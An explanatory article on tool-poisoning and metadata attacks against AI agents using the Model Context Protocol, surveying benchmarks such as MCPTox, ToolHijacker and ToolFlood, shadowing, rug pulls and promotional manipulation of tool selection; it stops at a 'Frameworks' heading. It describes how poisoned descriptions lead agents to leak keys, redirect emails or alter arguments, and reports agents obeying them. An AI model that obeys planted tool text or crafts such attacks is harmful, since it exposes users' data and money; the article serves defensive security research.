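# How attacks on AI agents through tool descriptions and adversarial prompts scale

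## What is a tool description, and why can it mislead an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as one that reads a file, queries a database or sends an email. The model gets nearly all its information about a tool from a short piece of text called the tool's metadata. The metadata consists of a name, a schema listing the arguments (the values the model fills in when it calls the tool, such as a recipient or a file path), and a tool description, which explains in ordinary language what the tool does and when to use it. Whoever writes the metadata has some influence over what the agent does, and since 2025 security researchers have shown that a hostile author can use that influence to make agents leak files, misdirect emails or look up the wrong thing.

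Most of the published work concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source required its own custom connection before MCP. With MCP, a developer writes one MCP server, a program that offers tools, and any compatible application can use it. The standard has spread widely, and its maintainers revised it heavily in July 2026. Any agent that reads tool descriptions written by strangers has the same weakness, whether or not it uses MCP.

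### One tool call, step by step

MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. One client runs inside the host for each connected server. The servers supply the tools, and they can run on the user's own machine or elsewhere on the internet.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses a weather tool as its running example. When the client requests a list of tools, the server returns an entry for this one with its name (`weather_current`), a one-sentence description, and a schema. The schema has two arguments, `location` (required) and `units` (optional), each with a short description. The host merges the lists from all connected servers into one registry and puts it into the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce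 its next output. This usually happens before the user has asked for anything. Some hosts with very many tools load definitions only on demand, but even then the model receives a tool's definition before the tool runs.

Suppose the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model matches the request against the descriptions, picks `weather_current`, and writes a structured call with `location` set to San Francisco and `units` set to imperial. Although the user never mentioned units, the model supplied a value because the schema included one. The model only writes the call. The host intercepts it and routes it to the right server, which runs the function and returns a line of text giving 68°F and partly cloudy skies. The host appends that line to the conversation, and the model reads it and either answers the user or makes another call. On a long task, the agent repeats this loop many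 times.

The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself based on what is in its context. It also recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call, but the people who build hosts can choose whether to follow this recommendation.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes its context as a single sequence of tokens, or fragments of text. That sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the tool metadata, the user's request and the outputs of earlier calls. Developers label these parts and train models to give some labels more weight than others, but the labels are also tokens and the weighting is a learned tendency. Nothing in the mechanism stops a sentence in a tool description from steering the model just as a sentence from the user would. Programmers can largely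 avoid a comparable weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command, but language models have no separate channel for data.

MCP's maintainers accept this. They wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that models follow instructions they find in content, and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page or an email. Simon Willison, the software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, said that large language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

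Tool descriptions are an awkward case because the model is supposed to act on them. The maintainers' own advice on tool design relies on this. They suggest that if a shop's server deletes unused baskets after a day, its developer should say so in the description of the tool that creates a basket, so that the model can take it into account. A side experiment in *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 245 attack cases on real MCP servers, shows that descriptions can influence models even without an attack. The researchers rewrote the descriptions of harmless repository-management tools to include alarming security warnings, but left the functions unchanged. All four models tested kept calling the tools. GPT-5 and Grok-4 made the new repositories private, apparently because of the warnings, while GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B kept the default settings. The change was prudent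 in this case, but an attacker needs the same sensitivity to descriptions, and a model that ignored all guidance in them would also be worse at using legitimate tools.

Trust in a tool description therefore has to rest on something other than its text. In the overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, the maintainers tell developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but add that the protocol cannot enforce this. In practice, the maintainers wrote on the MCP blog, most clients trust a server once it is installed and make no finer distinction. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, audited the code of twelve configurations of agent frameworks, the software between the protocol and the model, and found no deliberate defence against hostile descriptions in any of them. Frameworks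 insert the description into the context word for word, and MCP sets no limit on its length or content.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and tool poisoning

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from the instructions it should follow. In direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model, usually to bypass the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that an agent reads while working for its user, and the user becomes the victim. This attacker does not need to control any tool, because a legitimate email tool will deliver a malicious email to the agent.

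Tool poisoning is prompt injection carried by tool metadata. It requires the user's host to connect to a server that the attacker controls. In the scenario that Shaikh and Montaruli study, the attacker publishes a server as a software package or a registry entry, and the victim installs it. The attacker can then alter the tool descriptions, argument schemas and outputs, but has no access to the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the framework's code or the model's weights. Persuading someone to install a server is presumably harder than sending an email, but it puts the attacker's text in the context from the start, in the part that the model uses for guidance.

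A poisoned description can also act earlier than hostile text in a tool's output, which has no effect until the agent calls the tool that fetches it. The description is already in the model's context during planning, before any tool has run, and it stays there whether or not the agent calls the tool it describes. Researchers call this implicit tool poisoning when the agent never calls the poisoned tool and the harm comes through other, legitimate tools.

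A case from Zong and colleagues shows how altered tool metadata can mislead an agent, though the only harm here is a wrong answer. A user asks about holdings in Johnson & Johnson, whose stock-market ticker is JNJ. The attacker controls the finance tool's metadata and has altered the information about the ticker argument so that it points to TSLA, Tesla's ticker. The agent, which runs on GPT-4o, plans correctly but enters TSLA as the ticker. The call is well formed and the tool exists, so the protocol has no grounds to reject it. One automatic checker in the benchmark records that the user's task failed, and another records that the attack succeeded. This was a static attack, meaning that the attacker uses a fixed text and does not revise it in response to the target.

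The two checkers are separate because an agent can complete the user's task and achieve the attacker's goal in the same run, for example by giving a correct answer while also sending a file somewhere it should not go. Slightly more than half the cases in the benchmark are stealth attacks of this sort, designed to achieve the attacker's goal without alerting the user.

### From hostile web pages to hostile tools

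Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, before MCP existed. They showed that hostile text in data an application retrieves from outside can override the developer's instructions to the model, and they demonstrated this on several systems, including GPT-4. Attacks that put such text in tool metadata drew attention two years later.

On 1 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published a warning about MCP titled *MCP Security Notification*. In it, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer introduced the name "tool poisoning attack" for what they classed as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. They started from the observation that the model receives a tool's whole description, while the user typically sees a simplified version or only the tool's name.

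They tried the attack on Cursor, a coding agent, using a tool that claimed to add two numbers. The attacker controlled the tool's metadata, including an argument that addition does not need. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a configuration file and a private login key from the user's machine and sent their contents to the attacker's server through that argument. Cursor did ask the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not display the full arguments, so the key never appeared on screen. These demonstrations used a fixed description. They showed that the attack could work on a widely used product, but did not measure how often it would. Later benchmarks did, such as MCPTox, which tests poisoned descriptions against real servers.

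The same notification described what Invariant Labs called a rug pull: a change to a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. MCP makes this easy because it allows tool lists to change, for ordinary reasons such as a new feature or a withdrawn permission. A server can notify the client of a change, the client typically fetches the new list, and the host updates the tools available to the model, even in the middle of a conversation. An honest update and a hostile one travel by the same route. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer compared the problem to the Python Package Index, a public library of software from which people have downloaded packages that turned harmful in a later version. (Some authors use "rug pull" more broadly. Zong and colleagues apply it to any tool whose behaviour changes after a period of good conduct, whether or not the description changes with it.)

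The third idea in the notification is shadowing, in which one server's tool description changes how the agent uses another server's tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The description of the adding tool contained text about the email tool. When the user asked the agent to send an email to a named recipient, the agent used the trusted tool but addressed the message to the attacker instead. The substitution was visible only in the call's arguments. The agent did not need to call the malicious tool for the attack to work.

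The Model Context Protocol's architecture description lists as a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and it leaves the host to enforce that boundary. Shadowing does not literally break this rule, because the malicious server only adds text to the registry and reads nothing from other servers. But the boundary disappears once the host puts every server's descriptions into the same context, so a user cannot judge the danger of a tool by inspecting that tool alone. Inspection is even less useful against a rug pull, in which a server changes its description after approval. Invariant Labs pointed out that a server that does this and then shadows another server's tool can hijack an agent without appearing in the user's log of tool calls.

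### Measuring success, and what can scale

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of valid test cases in which the attacker's goal is reached. If 10 of 200 cases crash for unrelated reasons and the attack succeeds in 38 of the rest, the ASR is 38/190, or 20%. When two studies report different rates, their denominators may differ. *MCP-SafetyBench* reports the rate as a share of tasks, whereas *AgentArmor* (2025), which describes a defence that analyses an agent's actions as it runs, divides successful attacks by all attacks. The two methods give the same rate when there is one attack per task. If an attacker makes ten attempts at every task and succeeds once on each, the rate is 10% per attempt and 100% per task.

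Studies also define "success" differently. Shaikh and Montaruli object that earlier benchmarks of MCP poisoning count an attack as successful when the model writes the call the attacker wanted, without confirming that any tool ran. They executed the calls and set up their own server to record whether stolen data arrived.

An ASR from a static attack describes an attacker who writes one text and leaves it. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in the light of how the target responds, and for that a single percentage is too little. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses the attack resistance rate after *k* attempts, or ARR@k: the share of scenarios in which none of the first *k* adaptive attempts succeeds. If $T_i$ is the number of the first successful attempt in scenario $i$, and infinite where no attempt ever succeeds, then over $n$ scenarios

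$$\mathrm{ARR@}k = \frac{\#\{i : T_i > k\}}{n}.$$

In a hypothetical test of ten scenarios, the attacker first succeeds on attempts 1, 4, 4, 12, 30, 80 and 140 in seven of them, and is still failing after 150 attempts in the other three. The same agent then has an ARR@1 of 90%, an ARR@10 of 70%, an ARR@100 of 40% and an ARR@150 of 30%. Someone who allowed the attacker only one attempt per scenario would report an ASR of 10% and might call the agent fairly safe.

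ARR@k can only fall or stay level as *k* grows, and it can fall quickly even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, about 82% of scenarios would withstand ten attempts and about 5% would withstand 150. Real adaptive attempts are not independent, because each revision draws on the response to the last. Scenarios also differ in difficulty. Researchers therefore have to measure the shape of the curve, because they cannot work it out from the first point.

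"Scaling" here covers four quantities. The first is the attacker's effort, which *k* counts directly and which researchers also express as computing time or money. The second is the attacker's capability, especially the strength of the model that writes and revises the attack when the attacker is an AI system. The third is the target's capability, because a more capable agent may recognise more attacks or may carry out hostile instructions more competently. The fourth is the size of the attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker's text can reach the model, which grows with every server a user connects.

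Most measurements of stronger or more persistent attackers concern tool outputs, while most measurements of poisoned tool descriptions use static attacks. A low ASR for a fixed description therefore does not show how often a persistent attacker could succeed by revising it. Similarly, even if ARR@k falls steeply for tool outputs, it may not do so for descriptions, because the attacker may get far less feedback from the target.

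## What can an altered tool description make an agent do?

An altered tool description can change which of several similar tools an agent calls, which tools it has to choose from, or what it enters when calling a tool it would have used anyway. In each case, the attacker needs different access and the user suffers a different kind of loss. All the experiments in this section concern text in tool metadata, not text that tools return.

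Many systems run a retriever before the language model chooses a tool, a step that the weather example left out. An agent with a handful of tools can read every description, but thousands of descriptions would overload its context. The retriever is a smaller model that turns the user's request and each tool's metadata into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The system passes the *k* tools closest to the request to the language model, which picks one.

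### Getting the agent to prefer the attacker's tool

Suppose several tools in a catalogue can turn a street address into coordinates, and an attacker publishes another. To draw calls away from the others, the attacker needs only to control the new tool's metadata and know roughly what users will ask for. The metadata influences the model when it compares the tools, before it writes a call. The harm follows once the tool runs, because its owner receives the agent's arguments and can send back a false result. As Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) point out in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, an agent sees only what a tool returns, so it cannot distinguish an honest tool from one that does the same job and also copies the data.

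Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, treated the choice of such a description as an optimisation problem. Their attack, ToolHijacker, has to get past both the retriever and the model. Let $D$ be the catalogue, $d$ the planted tool's name and description, and $q_1, \dots, q_m$ different ways of asking for the same task. Write $R_k$ for the $k$ entries that the retriever returns and $E$ for the entry that the model then picks. The attacker wants the $d$ that achieves

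$$\max_d \ \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{\,i : E(q_i,\ R_k(q_i;\, D\cup\{d\})) = d\,\}.$$

This quantity is the attack success rate over the *m* requests. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot query the target's model or retriever and has not seen the other tools or the users' requests. The attacker therefore cannot calculate the rate, and has to develop the description on stand-ins for all of these without knowing whether it will work on the real system.

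The agents usually picked the planted tool. The researchers used two public collections, MetaTool with 199 tools and ToolBench with 9,650. They tested seven tasks per collection, with 100 versions of the request for each task. Without an attack, the eight models they tested picked a suitable tool at least 87% of the time. With one planted tool in the catalogue, GPT-4o picked it for 96% of requests on MetaTool and 85% on ToolBench. The lowest rate for any model, across both versions of the attack, was 70%. The planted tool reached the top five for at least 95% of ToolBench requests, despite competing with thousands of others.

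A model may not choose a tool even when the retriever returns it. In a test on a single task, the retriever returned a description developed only for retrieval every time, but GPT-4o chose it in 5% of cases. Older hand-written injections succeeded at most 32% of the time against GPT-4o, largely because the retriever seldom returned them.

ToolHijacker's descriptions often contain explicit orders to select the tool. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Attractive Metadata Attack* that an attacker doesn't need such orders. Their metadata is valid, contains no overt instructions, and reads like an ordinary product description. They simulated agents in ten settings, including portfolio management and IT operations, and gave each agent an invented user profile with eleven items of personal information. The developer's instructions prohibited the agent from disclosing these items.

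The reported success rates of 81–95% apply to an attacker who knows the agent's field and the tools it has. For an attacker who knows neither, the results depend heavily on the model:

| Model | Attacker knows the field and tools | Attacker knows neither |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 23.1% |

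Connecting the tools through MCP lowered most of these figures, but the informed attacker still succeeded at least 81% of the time. The leakage score was within two percentage points of the success rate for every model in the table, so the agents handed over the personal data nearly every time they called the malicious tool. The three open models still completed at least 97% of their tasks under the informed attack, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

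*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied a different kind of attacker, an ordinary company that sells a tool on a marketplace and wants agents to call it more often. The company can edit the tool's name and description, but not its argument schema. It can also see its competitors' listings, a sample of user requests, and statistics on how often agents choose its tool. The experiments covered ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation. For each task, the agent had five suitable tools to choose from, so an even split would give each tool 20% of the calls.

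Revised names and descriptions raised a tool's average share to 82% with DeepSeek Chat and 74% with gpt-oss-20B. The other four models were less affected, with shares ranging from 51% for Grok 3 Mini down to 34% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's effect because they use the best version found for each tool. When the researchers tried the descriptions on agents that hadn't been used to develop them, DeepSeek still chose the promoted tool about 60% of the time, whichever model had written the text, while Gemini and Llama mostly chose it between 20% and 40% of the time.

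Sneh and colleagues also tested a fixed piece of promotional text, added unchanged to every tool's description. It beat the individually revised descriptions on five of the six models and reached 89% on Grok 3 Mini. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from a general susceptibility to promotional language, which an attacker can exploit without any feedback or optimisation.

In ToolHijacker, the Attractive Metadata Attack and ToolTweak, software proposes a tool description, observes which tool an agent picks, and revises the description. The attacks get this feedback from different sources. ToolHijacker revises its text against stand-ins for the real target before publishing it, so the attack on the real target is static. The company in *ToolTweak* sees real usage figures and can keep revising after publication. When Sneh and colleagues took away the company's knowledge of user requests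 and competing tools, its share of selections by the most affected model fell from around 80% to around 60%.

Most of the models in these three studies are now old. In October 2026, Dai and colleagues retested two of the attacks on newer models, which had ten tools to choose from. Against GPT-5, ToolHijacker succeeded in 81% of cases on the researchers' own collection of MCP tools and 89% on MetaTool, and the Attractive Metadata Attack in 67% and 64%. Their own attack, which also revises descriptions against a stand-in, succeeded in 92% and 90%. Each attack succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against Llama-3.3-70B, the model on which the researchers had developed the descriptions, except the Attractive Metadata Attack on their own collection. The attacks succeeded somewhat less often against Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, but each still worked at least half the time.

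The retest also shows how much these figures depend on the set-up. ToolHijacker scored 99.7% against Llama-3.3-70B on MetaTool in the original study with five tools, but 83% in the retest with ten tools and 78% with twenty. No published test in this group covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the GPT-5 results are evidence only that the weakness outlasted one generation of models.

### Keeping valid tools out of sight

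The attacks above assume that honest tools are still among the candidates. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) removes them from the candidates. If an attacker's tools take all *k* places in the retriever's results, the model receives no honest tools, so comparing the candidates carefully doesn't help.

To do this, an attacker has to publish many tools, perhaps more than a hundred, and have a good idea of what users will ask for. The attacker doesn't need access to the retriever or the honest listings. Jawad and Brunel argue that open catalogues make mass publication realistic. In the official MCP Registry and similar directories, a free account or a cheap domain name is enough to publish, and operators deal with abuse mostly after it happens. The researchers exclude company catalogues that vet their publishers, because an attacker would first have to compromise a trusted publisher.

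They measured the effect on retrieval separately from the effect on the agent. If $A$ is the set of planted tools and $Q$ the set of test requests, the top-*k* domination rate is

$$\mathrm{TDR} = \frac{\#\{\,q \in Q : R_k(q) \subseteq A\,\}}{\#Q},$$

the share of requests for which the attacker holds every place. The attack success rate is the share for which the agent goes on to call one of the planted tools. The two can diverge in either direction. An agent may pick a planted tool even when honest ones are still visible, and it may call nothing when every candidate looks wrong.

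On a version of ToolBench with 11,759 tools, an average of 145 planted tools, about 1.2% of the catalogue, took all five places for 91% of requests. The requests were new, but they were for tasks the attacker had prepared for. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini then called a planted tool in 95–96% of cases. The planted metadata has to match the requests. With 200 added tools that were not fitted to any particular request, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time. Fewer tools also had an effect if they were carefully chosen. With five, the attacker took every place for 31% of requests and received 64% of the calls, and with 25 these figures were 81% and 93%.

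The planted tools in the experiment did nothing, so the direct harm was that the user's task failed. A real attacker could supply working tools that steal data, and the agent would have no legitimate tool to use instead. The model could avoid the planted tools only by calling no tool at all, which GPT-4o occasionally did. In one test, every tool available to GPT-4o was planted for 89.4% of requests, but it called one for only 84.8%.

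Jawad and Brunel tried six defences, and the best was to limit each publisher to two tools in the results. This reduced complete domination to zero, but the agent still called a planted tool 41% of the time, and an attacker with several accounts could evade the limit. A filter that looks for hostile instructions changed nothing, because the planted descriptions contained none. The experiments covered only ten tasks on each collection, all with requests that the attacker could anticipate, so they do not show that a flood of this size would hide tools from users with unusual requests.

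### Changing what the agent enters in a trusted tool

The most direct harm may come from an agent that picks the right tool but gives it the wrong arguments. In the shadowing demonstration by Invariant Labs, the description of an addition tool caused the model to redirect an email when it wrote the arguments for the email tool.

*MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of attacks on MCP and places to defend against them, calls this parameter poisoning. It gives a file path, a stock ticker and an account identifier as examples of what an attacker might change. *MCPTox*, a benchmark by Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), separates such cases from function hijacking, in which the agent calls a legitimate tool other than the one the user's request requires. Function hijacking can also take the form of implicit tool poisoning. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) automatically developed descriptions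 for this and reached success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model.

To change an argument in a call to a trusted tool, the attacker must get a description into the same context as that tool, and must know or guess that the user has it. Guessing is often easy because email and file tools are common, and anyone can inspect the metadata of a publicly available server. If the host retrieves only the few tools closest to each request, the description of a tool for adding numbers may not reach the model when the user asks to send an email, an obstacle that the studies of tool selection do not face. The attacker would then need a tool that also looks relevant to email. This problem does not arise with a small registry, where the host loads every tool.

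The damage depends on what the trusted tool is allowed to do. A malicious tool that the agent selects for weather requests receives the user's location and little else. A changed argument in a call to a payment tool could send the user's money to the wrong recipient, using the user's own credentials and a service the user chose. A changed argument is also harder to notice, because the log shows the expected tool with one wrong value, whereas a successful ToolHijacker attack leaves an unfamiliar tool in the log. A rule that lets the agent call only approved tools would not have stopped the misdirected email.

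In most studies of tool selection, researchers revised the descriptions by testing them on an agent, but the Invariant Labs demonstration and the cases of changed arguments in *MCPTox* used fixed texts.

### Advertising, attack and fair competition

Malicious descriptions that change the arguments in an agent's tool calls often look different from ordinary ones, since a calculator's description has no legitimate reason to mention email recipients. Descriptions that influence which tool an agent selects are harder to police. A company promoting its weather tool and a thief promoting a data-stealing copy can publish exactly the same sentence, even though the tools do different things when they run.

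People also find it hard to tell genuine descriptions from malicious ones. Dai and colleagues asked volunteers to rank one genuine description and five malicious ones from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The genuine description averaged 4.03, and the description from the researchers' own attack averaged 4.00. Volunteers found ToolHijacker's description, which contains plain orders, more suspicious, with an average rank of 2.68.

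In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested ordinary sales language that contained no attack. Each trial gave GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini a user's request and two tool listings, and the model had to call exactly one of the tools. Wang added praise that can't be checked, such as "world-class", to one listing and alternated the order of the two. Combining several kinds of praise raised a tool's share of the calls by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. On subject areas that Wang held back until the analysis was fixed, the gains were 35 and 31 points. A verifiable technical specification had less effect than the combined praise on nano and about the same effect on mini.

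Both are small models, and the results are provisional until independent raters have checked the phrases. In an earlier, exploratory round with a wider range of models, a sales-heavy listing beat a neutral one in 95% of trials with DeepSeek-V3 and 68% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the effect differs a good deal between models.

Sneh and colleagues argue that an altered description can harm a competing provider even when the agent is choosing between two equally good tools. Tool platforms often charge by use, so wording can move revenue from one company to another, much as search engine optimisation does on the web. An attack can also turn from persuasion to imitation. When Gemini played the company in *ToolTweak* and could not raise its tool's share of selections, it sometimes copied a competitor's name. The programming interface rejected the duplicates, and the researchers restored the earlier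 name.

Praise in a tool description can also harm users by leading an agent to choose a tool that cannot do the job. Wang tested this with pairs in which the praised tool was inadequate. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when the tool fell short on a number, such as a file-size limit, praise raised nano's choice of the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. In the worst case, a request involving a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

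No individual provider has much reason to hold back. Wang models this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two tools are equally good and that praise multiplies a tool's odds of being picked by $\kappa$. A provider who praises alone gets $\kappa/(\kappa+1)$ of the calls instead of half. A provider who stays silent while the other praises gets $1/(\kappa+1)$, and can return to half by joining in. The gain from praising is the same in both situations:

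$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+1}-\frac{1}{2} \;=\; \frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\kappa+1} \;=\; \frac{\kappa-1}{2(\kappa+1)}.$$

Wang estimates $\kappa$ at about 23 for nano and 10 for mini, so praising a tool gains its provider 46% and 41% of all calls, respectively. Both providers therefore praise their tools unless doing so costs more than those calls are worth, and each still gets half the calls. Wang's model covers a market with two tools, and the size of the effect in a catalogue of thousands is unknown.

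Competition between tools would still be unfair if every sales phrase were removed from their descriptions. *BiasBusters* (2025) defines tool-selection bias as a systematic preference for some tools for reasons unrelated to their usefulness, which can arise without an attacker. When Wang gave the models two identical listings, the first got about 72 percentage points more of the calls than the second, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second. Whoever orders a catalogue can therefore influence which tools agents call, and inspecting the descriptions would not reveal this.

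Wang concludes that the operators of tool registries are better placed to fix this than the developers of agents. In the exploratory round, a warning in the developer's instructions reduced the effect of sales language in only one of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A "Sponsored" label reduced it in four of the five, though they usually still chose the promoted tool more often. Replacing the prose with fixed fields for each tool's capabilities and limits worked best for nano, raising its correct choices from 49% to 88% on tasks decided by a numerical limit. Wang also recommends that registries hide sales text from the agent and vary the order of the listings. Nobody has tested these changes together in a working registry. The operator would also have to check that the fields are true, since a dishonest provider could enter false numbers.

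## How often do agents follow poisoned descriptions, and do newer models resist better?

In April 2025, Invariant Labs showed that a poisoned tool description could make a coding agent leak a login key, but not how often this would happen. Researchers have since tested dozens of models on fixed sets of poisoned descriptions, and the attacks succeed anywhere from almost never to almost always. Tests on models from 2024 and 2025 suggested that more capable models obey poisoned descriptions more often. A larger test in July 2026 found that the newest Claude models almost never obeyed them, while models from four other companies obeyed in more than 40% of cases.

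These are all static attacks.

### MCPTox and inverse scaling

Wang and colleagues built the MCPTox benchmark on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They used language models to draft user requests and poisoned tools, then checked the results by hand, producing 1,348 test cases in ten risk categories. In each test, the model's context contained a server's full list of legitimate tools and one poisoned tool. The user made an ordinary request, and the researchers recorded which tools the model tried to call and with what arguments. They counted an attack as successful only if the model wrote a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the attacker's instruction. They did not measure what the tools did after the call.

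The tests covered 20 model settings, with some models tested both with reasoning mode on and with it off. In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The mean attack success rate (ASR) was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, had the highest rate at 72.8%, and DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 were also above 70%. The lowest was 5.1%, for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with reasoning off.

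Very few attacks failed because the model noticed them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned text and done what the user asked. Wang and colleagues found that in another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. They counted these as failures because the attack was meant to work through trusted tools. The description had still influenced the model, so the attack success rate somewhat understates how often poisoned descriptions affect what models do.

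Attacks that changed an argument in a call the user wanted succeeded most often, at 46.7% on average. Attacks that made the agent call a different tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user's request matched the poisoned tool's apparent purpose, and 26.7% when the poisoned tool stayed in the background. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder for a model to detect because the rest of the call is what the user asked for.

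The researchers also put attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark of hostile text in tool outputs, into tool descriptions. On the smallest Qwen3 model, these attacks had an ASR of 0.1% with reasoning on and zero with it off, compared with 41.8% and 14.0% for the attacks written for descriptions. One reason may be that a tool's output is the most recent text in the context, while a description is one entry among many. A model's resistance to hostile outputs is therefore weak evidence about its resistance to hostile descriptions, and the reverse presumably holds too.

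More capable models were often more vulnerable, and this finding drew the most attention. Researchers call it inverse scaling when models get worse at a task as they get better in general. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to more capable models following instructions more faithfully, including those in poisoned descriptions. Their evidence comes mainly from Qwen3, which they tested at four sizes.

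In those results, turning reasoning on raised the ASR at every model size, by between 22 and 35 percentage points. Across the whole benchmark, the nine settings with reasoning average 54% and the eleven without it average 23%. The effect of size is much less regular. With reasoning on, the ASR was 41.8% at 8 billion parameters, 27.1% at 14 billion, 58.5% at 32 billion and 50.6% at 235 billion. The order was the same with reasoning off. Wang and colleagues point out that the 32-billion model was more vulnerable than the 8-billion one. However, the 14-billion model was less vulnerable than both, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one, so these results give only weak support to the claim that larger models are more vulnerable.

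### Two benchmarks that ran the tools

Two other benchmark papers made similar claims about capability, and both ran the tools. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 65 user tasks with six attacker goals to make 2,000 test cases. It gave each agent a workspace containing items such as personal data and login keys, then inspected the workspace to see whether the attack had worked. The mean ASR across nine models and twelve types of attack was 40.7%.

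That average combines attacks through descriptions, argument schemas and tool outputs. The only type that relied on the description alone succeeded 17.0% of the time, mostly because of Claude Sonnet 4 (66.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (52.5%). The rate was below 19% for each of the other seven models. Schemas that asked for information the tool did not need succeeded 74.0% of the time, although supplying an unnecessary value, such as the name of the model the agent runs on, is a less serious failure than stealing a file. Tool outputs that imitated a message from the user succeeded 50.7% of the time.

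Zhang and colleagues also found inverse scaling. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most user tasks under attack and had the highest ASR, 60.9%. Their explanation, which adds to the one from MCPTox, is that the attacker's goal also requires tool calls, so an agent that handles tools badly will often fail the attacker as well as the user.

In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested only poisoned tool descriptions. They ran the 32 cases in their benchmark, MCP-TDP, five times on each of eight models. An attack counted as successful if it left a trace in an isolated test environment, such as a new file or an entry in a server's log. GPT-4o carried out nearly every attack, and even the most resistant model, Qwen3 32B, carried out 72%. The agents also completed the user's own task at least 92% of the time, so most users would have seen nothing wrong.

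The average attack success rate was 82.8% when the attacker added a new tool and 95.2% when the attacker altered the description of a tool the agent already had. Altering an existing tool requires more access, because the attacker has to compromise a supplier or publish a hostile update.

Liu and colleagues call their version of inverse scaling a "Paradox of Capability", citing as evidence that weaker models sometimes escaped harm because they could not follow the attack's several steps. Qwen3 32B, for example, obeyed only 15% of the time when the attack required running system commands, but 96% or more in three of the other five categories. They also saw some DeepSeek and Claude agents carry out an attack, realise that the result conflicted with the user's request, and undo it. An agent can sometimes restore a deleted file this way, but it cannot undo the leak of data that has already left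 the machine.

### A larger test across frameworks

These benchmarks each used one agent set-up, so they could not show whether the software around the model makes a difference. Shaikh and Montaruli varied that software, testing 12 configurations (11 agent frameworks, plus OpenAI's programming interface with no framework) with 18 models from nine providers and 45 attack scenarios. They ran all 9,720 combinations on 22–24 July 2026.

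In each run, the agent connected to a malicious server and a legitimate one that had five tools for handling files and making web requests. A shared folder held a planted secret. The user then made a harmless request. In 26 of the 45 scenarios, the attacker's text was in a tool description. In the others, it entered the agent's context by other routes, including argument schemas, tool outputs and the agent's memory.

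A run counted as a successful attack if either of two independent checks was positive. The first searched every call the framework sent for signs of the attack, such as the attacker's address or the secret. The second looked for an incoming request in the log of a server that stood in for the attacker's. A malicious call that the model wrote but the framework never sent did not count, though MCPTox would have counted it.

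The attack succeeded in 2,113 runs and failed in 7,102. Another 237 ended in errors, and the researchers skipped 268, mostly because some frameworks did not support GPT-5.5. The overall rate is therefore

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{2113}{2113+7102} = 22.9\%.$$

The rate was slightly higher, at 27.2%, for the 26 scenarios that used descriptions. The errors make little difference to the overall rate, which would be 22.4% if every failed run had resisted the attack and 24.9% if none had. Repeating the full experiment gave almost the same total, and 93.5% of individual combinations had the same outcome both times.

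The 2,113 attacks counted as successes covered several degrees of harm. The stand-in server received the secret in 255 of them (12.1%) and a request without the secret in another 487 (23.0%). In the remaining 1,371 (64.9%), the framework sent a call but the server received no request. Confirmed data theft occurred in 2.8% of all valid runs.

That figure is best read as a lower bound. Of the 1,371 calls with no matching request, 1,067 went to a tool on the malicious server itself, which recorded the call and returned a placeholder. A real attacker would have received whatever those calls contained. Another 290 read a planted file and sent nothing.

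#### Frameworks

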